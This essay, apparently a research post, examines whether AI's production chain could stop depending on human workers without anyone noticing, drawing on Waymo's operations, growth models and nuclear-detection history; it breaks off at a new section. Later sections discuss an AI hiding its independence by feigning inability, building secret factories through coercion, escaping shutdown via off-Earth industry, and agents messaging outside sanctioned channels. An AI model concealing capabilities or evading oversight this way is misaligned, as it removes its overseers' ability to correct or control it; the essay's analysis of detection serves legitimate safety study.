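Driverless taxis are one of the most mature services in which AI operates machines among the public. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistant, whose advice it can accept or reject. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, which together drove more than four million miles a week. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes about 300 full-time employees. Ordinary taxis covering the same distance would have needed about 6,700 full-time drivers if they averaged 15 miles an hour, a guess for mostly urban traffic. On that guess, remote assistance used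 less than a twentieth of the labour that driving would have, which fits Lee's prediction that machines will do 95 to 99 percent of a job.

About half of the assistants are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Some of the American staff form a team that handles collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing.

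The other human work is physical, and includes some jobs a driver used to do. A passenger who leaves a door open can immobilise a Waymo, so the company pays gig workers to close doors (Min, 2026, *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*). Tow truck drivers can earn more than $20 a door, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. The car may also play a recorded message asking anyone nearby to shut the door, and strangers often do it for free. Some cars run out of charge before they reach a charging station.

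Contractors at the depots clean up after the passengers. One told Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, that they had found something nastier than human faeces on a back seat. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, links the mess to the lack of a driver who might have deterred it. Automating the driving has therefore created some new work for people.

When critics ask about jobs, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, points out that people still rotate the tyres and work on the cars, and that charging companies run wires from the power utility (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*). The article also cites a 2024 study from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which estimates that making and servicing driverless cars takes about 190 workers for every 1,000 cars added each year, not for every 1,000 on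 the road. Waymo has lately been adding roughly 2,000 cars a year, which would mean fewer than 400 workers. The study forecast new jobs, so it probably leaves out most of the people who already make steel, batteries and chips.

Of the three abilities, Waymo's AI does most of the operating, while people do the repairs and build the cars and chargers. The time horizon matters here too, because one open door stops a car at once, while worn tyres would take months to stop the fleet. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's service "is not autonomous driving", because of the people behind the scenes. He is right that the service as a whole is not autonomous, but this seems too strict as a description of the driving.

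Human involvement can also go back up. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every city but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It had already paused those rides once that year for similar reasons. An observer in early autumn might have recorded that freeway driving no longer needed people at the wheel. Waymo's cars could drive thousands of miles on freeways but still couldn't handle a rare situation that human drivers deal with routinely.

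### What outsiders can see

Outsiders know a good deal about Waymo's output. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state regulators' data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, with almost half the miles driven without a passenger. A recall later revealed the exact size of the fleet, 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026* (Herger, 2026) reports that an enthusiast filmed a depot in the city and counted about 200 cars, 102 of them the newer model.

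The human work is much harder to see. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent seven American operators 14 questions about remote assistance, including how often people intervene, according to his office. When it published the findings, the office criticised "a stunning lack of transparency" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). These companies carry passengers on public roads under state permits, and a chip factory or private data centre has less reason than they do to disclose how its work gets done.

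Observers can estimate the size of data centres in other countries. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7 percent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, so the estimate is important evidence of how much AI China can run. It would have been the same whether technicians or robots were replacing the failed servers.

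Human workers leave traces, such as full car parks, buses at shift changes and canteen deliveries. An analyst with regular satellite photographs could count the cars outside a plant for years, and a steady fall while output rose would be worth investigating. But the cars might belong to security guards or visiting salespeople, and an empty car park might mean the staff now work from a control room in another city. Payrolls, contractors' invoices and repair logs would settle more of these questions, though the companies hold those records.

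Even a company with complete records would see only its own part of the chain. Waymo can count its remote assistants and find out from its contractors how many people clean its cars, but it has no obvious reason to know how many people run the power stations that supply its chargers. Payroll records also leave out unpaid help, such as a passer-by shutting a car door.

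## Why the change could be gradual

People might not know when the AI production chain stopped needing them, both because records are patchy and because the change may have no clear date. Cotra expects "an ambiguous period" in which AI does most of the research and many robots are at work, but people still do some tasks and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

The argument for a gradual change has three premises. First, the supply chain behind AI consists of a huge number of tasks, from scrubbing quartz to repairing power lines. Second, companies hand each task to machines when that becomes cheaper, which happens at different times for different tasks. Third, nobody can tell in advance which task will be the last to need a person. If all three are true, the human share of the work shrinks over many years, and near the end nobody can tell whether the remaining workers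 are still needed.

### How machines take over a task

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the moment when a firm switches from people to machines. Suppose one unit of machinery does ψ_k units of a task and costs r, while one unit of labour does ψ_ℓ units and costs w. The firm uses machines when

ψ_k / r ≥ ψ_ℓ / w.

If machines improve smoothly, a firm switches from people to machines for a task when the two cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti find in American data that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. A chip factory that replaced its last technician with a robot might therefore produce no more the next day.

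Their model also assumes that tasks never go back to people. That seems reasonable over decades, but it can fail from one month to the next, as Waymo's suspension of driverless freeway rides shows.

Some evidence suggests that AI's abilities also improve smoothly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI goes quickly from failing at a kind of task to mastering it (a crashing wave) or gets better at nearly everything at once (a rising tide). Experienced workers rated AI's answers to more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, and their more than 60,000 ratings pointed to a rising tide. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long.

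AI's success rate was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69 percent. But the study left out purely physical work, so the figure covers only the written part of a repairer's job. Smooth progress could still lead to sudden replacement. A power company that tolerates one failure in a thousand would keep its operators while AI's success rate climbed from 60 to 99.8 percent, then might replace them all within a year once the rate reached 99.9 percent.

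Small doubts about each task can add up to a large doubt about the whole chain. Suppose people still do 1,000 tasks, and for each one there is a 99.9 percent chance that machines could take over in time if everyone left. If these chances are independent, the chance that machines could take over all 1,000 is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. An engineer could call any one task solved, even though the chain would probably fail. A robot that could do one of these jobs could presumably do many similar ones, so the true figure might be higher, but nobody would know by how much.

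Companies would have little reason to test whether AI could do the work without people. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that nobody would bother to hand AI research over to AI when it could only just do the work. A chip maker has even less reason to try running without its staff.

### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast AI could expand physical production, divides the change into three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour. Manual workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do, advises them in real time and coordinates large projects. The note's guess is that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs after AI took over their old ones would double it again.

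In the second stage, robots take over a growing share of the physical work, and people keep only the tasks where they have a strong advantage. Eventually robots do all of this work better than people, and networks of factories can make the machines needed to produce more machines. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things and copy themselves much faster than large ones can.

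During the first stage, the number of people doing physical work for AI could rise. Their bargaining power might still fall, since workers who only follow instructions are easy to replace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also expect a relatively gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, describes a similar decline for a machine industry in space, using Mars as an example. The industry would first import precision components, special tools and spare parts from Earth, then make more and more of them itself. Potapov calls its dependence on people "neither binary nor permanent". As the dependence declined, the chance that people could shut the AI down would decline too. He argues that an AI with the option of building such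 an industry would have a reason to cooperate early on, when a conflict could cut off the supplies it still needed.

This argument is convincing for the risk of shutdown, because every computer the AI moved to Mars would be one fewer that people on Earth could easily switch off. It is less convincing for survival, because the colony could still depend entirely on its last 1 percent of imported parts.

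### The last one percent

Lee agrees that automation will be gradual, but doubts that it will be complete any time soon. If companies keep pairing specialised machines with human helpers, as he expects, replacing the helpers might never be profitable. The second premise (that companies automate a task when doing so becomes cheaper) would then explain why automation stopped at 95 to 99 percent.

The remaining work is also scattered. Lee's examples include logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawling under buildings to connect it. Suppose the chain has a million sites with ten workers each, and machines take over 99 percent of the work. If the remaining people could all work in one place, 100,000 would be enough. Keeping one person at every site day and night would take about four million people. Travelling repair crews could reduce that number wherever a site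 can wait a few days for help, though probably not at a power station.

Lee thinks millions of people, or even hundreds of millions, could end up doing such work. He also warned against extrapolating from early success. He said Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 percent would take.

Jones and Tonetti's model supports Lee on the importance of the last few tasks. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that a lot of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In the simplest version of their equation, with two tasks and an elasticity of substitution of one half, output is

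Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

If machines and people each produce 1 unit of their task, total output is 0.5. If the machines' output rises to 100 and the people's stays at 1, total output rises only to 0.99, so a hundredfold improvement in one task slightly less than doubles the total.

Jones and Tonetti project that economic growth will reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, they project that growth will explode, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These dates are speculative because the paper is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated in each year, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

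Weak links also give companies a reason to automate the remaining human work. Replacing a person who carries parts to a robot may not be worthwhile today. But if everything else in the factory became a hundred times more productive, carrying parts would limit the whole factory's output, and the owner would pay a great deal to speed it up. I expect this to shorten Lee's last stage considerably, though a suitable robot may not exist, however much the owner is willing to pay.

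### Knowledge nobody wrote down

Lee's other main objection is that chip workers know things that are not in any textbook. *Learning to build the bomb*, a Physics Today article on how countries acquire nuclear expertise, quotes a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People mostly acquire it by working beside someone more experienced, according to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025).

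Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge for profit, and some have started collecting the data. Hadid and Khandekar (2026) report in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* that factory workers in India are wearing cameras to record how they do their jobs. Zhou (2026) reports in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* that robotics companies in China are recruiting large numbers of people for similar work with sensors and head-mounted cameras.

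A camera can record what a worker's hands do, but not how hard they press or what the worker is listening for. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists described judging problems by sight, touch and smell. One had tried to get ChatGPT to help fix a robot at remote desert and volcano sites, but found the fault too hard to explain. An AI with its own cameras and touch sensors would not need the explanation, so this example is weaker evidence about future robots than about chatbots.

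Lee questioned whether replacing a chip factory's staff would be very profitable, since it would save their wages but might not make the machines run faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the real obstacle was the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America. If he is right, companies would have good reason to try to automate that expertise, because it is very valuable and very hard to copy, but they may not succeed.

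Their interviewer, Clara Collier, asked Cotra about a harder case, the thousands of obscure components that the chain depends on. Companies have much less reason to train AI to make each of these than to make chips. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take over such jobs.

Cotra also thinks a sufficiently general AI could rediscover missing knowledge for itself. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, argues instead that no improvement in the models can recover expertise that nobody has recorded in a form AI can use. That claim is too strong, because engineers first found the right settings by trial and error, and a capable AI with the same machines could presumably find them again. This would take time and ruin wafers, and the AI would have to succeed before its stock of chips ran out.

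### Ten years or fifty

Cotra's ten-year forecast runs to early 2036, and she thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. One reason is that human bodies heal and can work for decades, and matching that may require an entirely different technology. Similarly, engineers can build airliners but not a mechanical bird that lands on a branch.

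They disagree less about how quickly factories can expand. Lee accepts that production becomes predictable once it is growing steadily. Humanoid makers are now shipping robots at a rate of roughly 44,000 a year. If that doubled every year, they would have built 100 million in about ten years. But Lee does not think today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of that growth. He expects another ten to twenty years to pass after the first prototype that can really replace a person before such robots are cheap, repairable and widespread.

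Cotra's forecast depends on companies automating software and physical work at the same time, and on large gains in general intelligence. The gains in intelligence seem more likely than the physical automation, because in 2026 AI achieved a lot in software but little in wiring or plumbing. Lee's experience with delivery robots is a good reason to expect delays, but it is weak evidence of how long they would last if AI could design the robots and run the factories.

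### Five people and one part

Independence may not come gradually even if automation does. Suppose an AI production chain needs 10,000 people. Five of them make a seal that every chip-making machine uses, and the chain has an 18-month supply of these seals. Assume that everyone else's work could stop for longer than that before anything failed.

| People still needed | Share of the original jobs automated | Endurance if everyone left |
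|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 18 months |
| 1,000 | 90% | 18 months |
| 5 | 99.95% | 18 months |
| 0 | 100% | No fixed limit |

Machines could replace 9,995 of the chain's 10,000 workers without increasing how long it can run without human help. Replacing the last five would then let it run indefinitely. A graph of the workforce would barely change at that point, even though dependence on humans had just ended.

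Let a_i be 1 if machines can do task i and 0 if they cannot. The extent of automation is the average of all the a_i, and independence is their product. If machines can do 999 of 1,000 tasks, the average is 0.999 but the product is 0.

A real chain would be less tidy. Power station operators might be essential within hours, so automating their jobs would lengthen endurance early on. Endurance would probably rise in steps, as machines closed whichever gap was most urgent.

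As with the robot fleet that runs short of chips and bearings, the AIs could become independent before anyone replaced the five, if the AIs could learn to make the seal and build the equipment for it within 18 months.

Pay could be misleading too. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* shows that automating some steps of a complex task increases demand for people in the remaining steps, while automating every step reduces it. The seal makers might therefore earn more than ever shortly before machines replaced them.

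The earlier decline still matters for human bargaining power, but it will not reveal whether the AIs could survive alone.

### Why the end could be fast

Production could grow very quickly once machines no longer needed people. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The estimate uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

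Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a central estimate of 0.56 a year for the growth rate g at today's operating hours. Output doubles every ln 2 / g years, so this means a doubling time of about 15 months. If equipment runs around the clock, g rises to 0.79 and output doubles in between ten and eleven months. Labour costs hardly matter. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the economy would still double in just over two years.

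Today's economy would need time to change, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that energy production would probably take four to five years to double the first time and about half as long the second. Factory employment might even rise during the early boom.

These calculations assume that AI can already do all the cognitive work people do, including controlling robots. Binder concedes that current systems are not close to this. The yearly doubling therefore describes what could happen after full automation, and is not evidence that the last human jobs will disappear quickly.

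Binder has an answer for the case where a few tasks prove hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. Lee would presumably dispute both steps, since a former lorry driver cannot immediately tend a chip-making machine in Taiwan, and four years may not be enough to automate the jobs that proved hardest to automate.

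Another objection, raised by readers in the comments on Part 1, is that chip production might not double every year, however much companies spent on it. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not investigated the problem in detail. An older criticism, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), is that production cannot grow beyond what people want to consume. This argument is stronger for GDP than for physical output, since governments in an arms race could keep buying machines long after consumers had enough.

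Economists who expect slow growth disagree with Binder mostly about when full automation will arrive. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once the last weak links are gone.

Forethought expects the later stages to accelerate. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that self-copying production could double in about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of capable AI to run it. Experience from each doubling would make robots cheaper, so the growth rate might double after every one to five doublings of the stock. Nanotechnology might eventually double in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats do.

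The note describes itself as rough, and its figures assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. It reports finding no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper, so it uses rates from other industries. Fruit flies are good evidence that fast self-copying is physically possible, but weak evidence of when engineers could achieve it.

AI's dependence on humans could decline slowly and still end quickly. The chain in the example could take twenty years to go from needing 10,000 people to needing five, then replace those five and begin doubling every year. From then on, a year-old count of its robots would include only half of them.

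## Why the change could go unnoticed

The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet bomb was badly wrong, but the Air Force's filters revealed the mistake within weeks. An equally wrong forecast of AI independence might never be corrected. Detection in 1949 depended on five conditions, and Sputnik met most of them too, largely because the Soviet Union helped. Pravda's *Announcement of the First Satellite* (1957), printed the morning after the launch, gave the satellite's two radio frequencies and the times it would pass over Moscow, and said that radio amateurs could pick up the signals.

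| Condition | Soviet bomb, 1949 | Sputnik, 1957 | End of AI's dependence on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event at a definite moment | Explosion on 29 August | Launch on 4 October | Perhaps none |
| A trace that outsiders can measure | Radioactive dust in the upper air | Radio signals | Mines, factories and robots, which look the same either way |
| Something known to compare it with | Debris from American bombs | Published frequencies and orbit | No earlier case |
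| Sensors already in place | Aircraft filters and rain collectors | Ordinary radio receivers | Payrolls and repair logs, mostly private |
| Somebody whose job is to watch | AFOAT-1 | Hardly necessary | Apparently nobody |

The last two gaps look fixable. Eisenhower's 1947 order created a group to watch for a Soviet bomb, and some money for sensors followed. A government could do the same for AI by telling an agency to track how much AI depends on humans and making companies open their records. It is much less clear what that agency should look for.

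### A fact about what would happen

AI would be independent of humans if its production chain could keep running after people stopped working. The chain could have this ability for years while millions of people still worked in it, just as a glass can be fragile for years without breaking.

The closest thing to an event might be a software release. Suppose the last job in the whole supply chain that still needs humans is realigning one kind of machine in chip factories. Then an AI company releases a model that can work out how to do it. If the factories' robots can run the new model, the chain no longer depends on humans from that day. The release date would be public, but the same technicians would realign the machines the next morning, and nobody would have reason to think the dependence had ended.

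### Nobody hands the work over early enough

A company could test whether AI can manage without its human staff by sending them all home. Cotra suggests that no company would do this when AI could only barely manage alone. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines tens of thousands of AI agents doing AI research without humans. They write "huge piles of horrendous slop code" but still advance the field a little over several years. These agents would be adequate in her sense, but a company would have to give up nearly all its progress for years to find that out.

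The same reasoning applies to the whole chain. Let Y(H, M) be its output with people, Y(0, M) its output without them, and W what the people cost. Replacing everybody pays only when

Y(H, M) − Y(0, M) < W.

Suppose the chain produces output worth 100 with people and 6 without them, needs 5 to replace what wears out, and pays 20 in wages. The chain could survive without people, because 6 is more than 5. But its owners would lose 94 in output to save 20 in wages, so they keep their staff. They have no financial reason to send everyone home until the machines can produce more than 80 alone. While output without people is between 5 and 80, the chain no longer depends on people, but its owners have no financial reason to test whether it does.

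Any estimate of how long that would last is a guess. Cotra thinks AI research could go from adequacy to parity in a couple of years and reach supremacy within another year. If so, AI could be capable of keeping research going alone for about three years before people became a hindrance. This period could be longer in mining or chip-making, because robots take time to build.

Companies hand single tasks over to AI much earlier than whole chains of tasks. AI agents already write software that people used to write, and Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel. But each of these tests only one task, while people do the tasks around it and step in when something fails. A chain could pass many such tests and still stop if everyone left, because people were still doing one task that nobody had thought to hand over.

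The jobs that remain can also hide how much AI has improved. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that when machines take over some of them, employers quickly redefine the job around what AI cannot yet do. Cotra gives an example from GitHub, a website where programmers list faults in their software. Once AI can fix one kind of fault, people use it to fix all faults of that kind, which leaves only the faults it can't fix on the list. Anyone judging AI by the current list would think it had made no progress.

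Cotra describes chief executives who are officially in charge but have to let AI make every decision, because all their competitors do. They would keep their titles and salaries after the company had stopped needing their judgement, so an organisation chart would not show the change.

### Good news in the statistics

People could miss the change through inattention, even if no AI hid anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through competition alone, without any AI plotting to take it. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that let AI make decisions faster, and its suppliers would face the same pressure.

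In the milder version of their economic scenario, people stay rich. They live on shares, government payments or a basic income while machines take over more and more of the work and decisions. Gross domestic product (GDP) grows quickly and technology advances, so the economy seems to thrive by the usual measures. By the end, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations that have nothing to do with what people want.

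The change should show up in labour's share of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has stayed at around 60 percent in the United States for more than a century, and in their scenario it gradually falls towards zero. A government that watched it would eventually notice a fall that large. Kulveit and colleagues also describe American consumer spending as fairly stable, at around 70 percent of GDP, so a long decline there would be another clue.

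The AI production chain could become independent of human workers long before the rest of the economy did. Suppose the chain makes up 5 percent of GDP and, like the rest of the economy, pays out 60 percent of its income in wages. If machines replaced every person in it, labour's share of GDP would fall from 60 to 57 percent. People could easily attribute a fall that small over ten years to other causes, such as an ageing population or higher rents. And if companies kept employing people whom machines could already replace, the share would not fall at all.

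Labour's share can also fall too early. If people did 1 percent of the work in every industry and were irreplaceable, labour's share might be tiny while AI remained completely dependent on them. Wages are no better as a signal. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. The collapse would be a clear warning about the economy as a whole, but the much smaller AI chain might finish automating earlier, while wages were still growing.

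Expectations about automation could make wages even harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to take over. If young people stopped training as electricians some years before robots could do the wiring, electricians would become scarce and expensive. An economist might reasonably take their high wages as a sign of how much AI depended on them.

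Their main concern is human influence, which can end before or after AI stops depending on people. The thousand captive workers in the coercion example would have no influence over an AI that still needed them. A population of shareholders might keep its legal rights for years after AI could have managed alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people remain numerous and perhaps prosperous, and formal authority persists, but people have permanently lost their real influence. Voters in such a country could still take part in elections, so they might not notice that they had lost it.

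Governments might be focused on problems that seem more urgent anyway. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative scenario, set around 2049, in which officials rush emergency relief to industries that visibly collapse but do nothing about the slow decline of human economic participation. Officials behaved similarly in the 1940s, when they cut the budget for detecting a Soviet bomb because the bomb seemed years away.

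### Who would want it known

Somebody could also conceal the change deliberately, but they would need a motive. States that test nuclear weapons often want their enemies to know, because a bomb can't deter enemies who don't know about it. The Soviet Union also wanted everyone to know about Sputnik. Sergei Korolev, the engineer who led the project, insisted that even "the most dilapidated receiver" should be able to pick up its signals, according to The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered*.

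In 1949 the Soviet government had good reasons to try to keep its bomb secret. Burr writes that it had only a handful of weapons it could deliver by the end of 1951, and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The discovery of the test also helped to prompt NSC 68, an American policy paper of April 1950 that called for the massive military spending Soviet leaders had hoped to avoid.

States face this choice with many secret weapons. According to Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, revealing a capability can bring political advantage, while hiding it keeps it effective in a war. They conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated, presumably because they then lose less by giving it away. States are also more likely to reveal it when they doubt that the adversary could find a countermeasure.

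An AI whose goal was independence from people would at first be in the same position as the Soviet Union in 1949. People could still cut off its power, stop deliveries of chips or refuse to build more robots. They would have less reason to do any of this if they thought it could not survive without them, so they would stay calm and keep supplying an AI that seemed to need them.

In Mohseni's bargaining model, an AI has the opposite incentive. If people's share of resources depends on how much the AI needs them, the AI gains by proving that it doesn't need them. The same AI could have both incentives at different times. It would do best to hide its independence while people could still respond, and to reveal it once they couldn't. Green and Long would likewise expect a state to reveal a weapon once its rivals could no longer respond. An AI that announced its independence at that stage would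 be telling the truth, but too late to help people.

A capable AI's silence about whether it still depends on people would therefore be weak evidence that it does, just as Israel's silence was weak evidence that it had no bomb. None of this shows that any AI wants to be free of people.

### Pretending, or building in secret

An AI could hide its independence in two ways. It could understate its abilities in ordinary factories, for instance by calling a technician for a fault it could have fixed. Or it could acquire a production chain that people did not know about, perhaps through the kind of coercion Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence. She cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a misaligned AI does this.

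METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

These findings make it more plausible that AI systems could pretend to be less able than they are, since that would depend on what they write in logs and reports. The findings are very weak evidence for hidden factories. An agent can post a message in a fraction of a second, but a chip factory costs billions of dollars to build and needs quartz, power and spare parts for as long as it runs.

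Models would find it hard to keep pretending that they can't do expensive jobs. Companies want to automate those jobs and would try several models on each, so one rival that did the work would expose the others. The pretence would be easiest to keep up on rare, obscure tasks that hardly anyone tests. Those tasks, such as making the seal that only five people know how to make, are also the most likely to determine whether the chain can run without people.

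### The case for being noticed

A self-sufficient AI population would own or control an enormous amount of heavy equipment, which people are good at noticing. Researchers have studied this most closely for data centres, because a treaty limiting AI would require inspectors to find secret ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard measure of AI computing, draw about 130 megawatts. It also cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could start with a list of those data centres, although there will be more of them now.

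They could also track the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of which have traceable owners. Many of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If each drew as much power as an H100, together they would need about 1.3 gigawatts, slightly more than the planned site at Abilene, which is too large to hide.

A smaller site might escape notice. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 H100s' worth of computing would be difficult but that nobody can fully rule it out. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more electricity than such a site needs, so its owner could use similar reactors instead of the public grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using infrared images and suppliers' records to find hidden sites, and checking building plans for hidden rooms. It concedes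 that these methods would not easily find underwater data centres or AI training spread over many small sites.

However, a hidden data centre would be only one part of what a self-sufficient AI needs. Its chips would wear out, and to replace them in secret the AI would also need a hidden chip factory, hidden mines and hidden robots to work in both. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that robots are physical objects, so makers have to build factories and find components before they can produce large numbers. Component suppliers would notice orders for millions of motors, as would tax offices, customs officers and neighbours. Any of the workers might also talk to a journalist.

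Most owners would not try to hide their automation. Companies advertise it to attract investors and customers. Hyperscale Data, for example, announced its order of humanoid robots before they were assembled. A chip maker that got a factory to run without staff would probably announce it too.

Narayanan's view of AI progress supports the same conclusion. Whatever happens inside AI companies, he expects AI to affect the rest of the world gradually, over decades, because it has to learn much of what it needs from use in real organisations. He assumes that warning signs will come before any disaster. If none came, he says, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement.

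Cotra replies that AI companies may use their systems mainly to speed up AI research and put little effort into products until that research has succeeded. Outsiders would then feel the change suddenly. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of these companies' research, as she expected, but the companies had discussed this openly. Her argument is also stronger for software than for mines and power stations, which cannot be built inside an AI laboratory.

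### What a visitor to the factory could tell

Those who expect the change to be noticed seem right that a complete, hidden industrial supply chain is very unlikely, unless AI could do without most of today's equipment. They also seem right that nobody would overlook the growth of a large robot workforce.

The last essential person could stop being essential without anyone knowing. A visitor to a chip factory with 2,000 robots and 20 people could count both groups, ask the people what they did all day, and still not know whether the robots could take over their work before something important broke. The manager might not know either. Satellite pictures can give a fair idea of a data centre's size, but they would be even less help with this question.

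Companies' claims about automation would not settle whether AI still depended on humans. A factory that its owner calls fully automated may have nobody on the production line but still have a repair crew in the next building. Companies also have reasons to say different things to different people. Waymo presents its cars as driverless to passengers, but stresses the human jobs behind them when critics ask about employment. And a company can speak only for its own sites, while AI's independence depends on every company in the supply chain.

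Exaggerated early claims of full automation could make a later true report harder to believe. If a dozen companies announced factories without people, and reporters found a repair crew at each one, the thirteenth announcement might get no attention even if it were true. AFOAT-1, by contrast, was ready to take the real alarm seriously because it had investigated its false ones.

Narayanan attributes a missing warning to too little of the right measurement. That fits the present situation fairly well, because apparently nobody counts the people AI still depends on. Regular counts would test his expectation of gradual change. Without them, even gradual change could go unnoticed.

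### Machines too small to see

All this assumes that an independent AI would run on robots and chip factories. Cotra described to Lee tiny, self-copying machines that would need neither. She thinks they could plausibly make AI self-sufficient before robots were ready to run the existing chain. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that AI might eventually run inside machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

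A population of such machines could grow from almost nothing. A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram. If a machine of that weight doubled its numbers every three hours and never ran short of materials, its descendants would weigh about a milligram after just under four days, when they would still fit in a drop of water, and about a tonne after seven and a half days.

This is by far the most speculative part of the argument. Nobody has built a machine like this. Bacteria show that something so small can copy itself, but no bacterium runs anything like a modern AI model, and these machines would have to compute as well as copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra says it is hard to be confident that the probability is very low, but does not estimate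 it.

The research would leave traces even if the machines did not. Cotra's version begins in ordinary data centres and laboratories, where staff would know at least part of what they were working on and suppliers would have records of what they had sold. Those staff and records are probably the best chance of noticing anything. Somebody watching only copper mines, chip factories and humanoid shipments would see no change until the machines had multiplied enough to show up there.

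## Testing for independence and deciding when to raise an alarm

In 1949 technicians could take a sheet of filter paper off a plane and measure its radioactivity within hours. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to remove people from part of the production chain and record what stops. Companies have done this on a small scale for their own reasons, and strikes and storms have sometimes had a similar effect.

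### Sending the staff home

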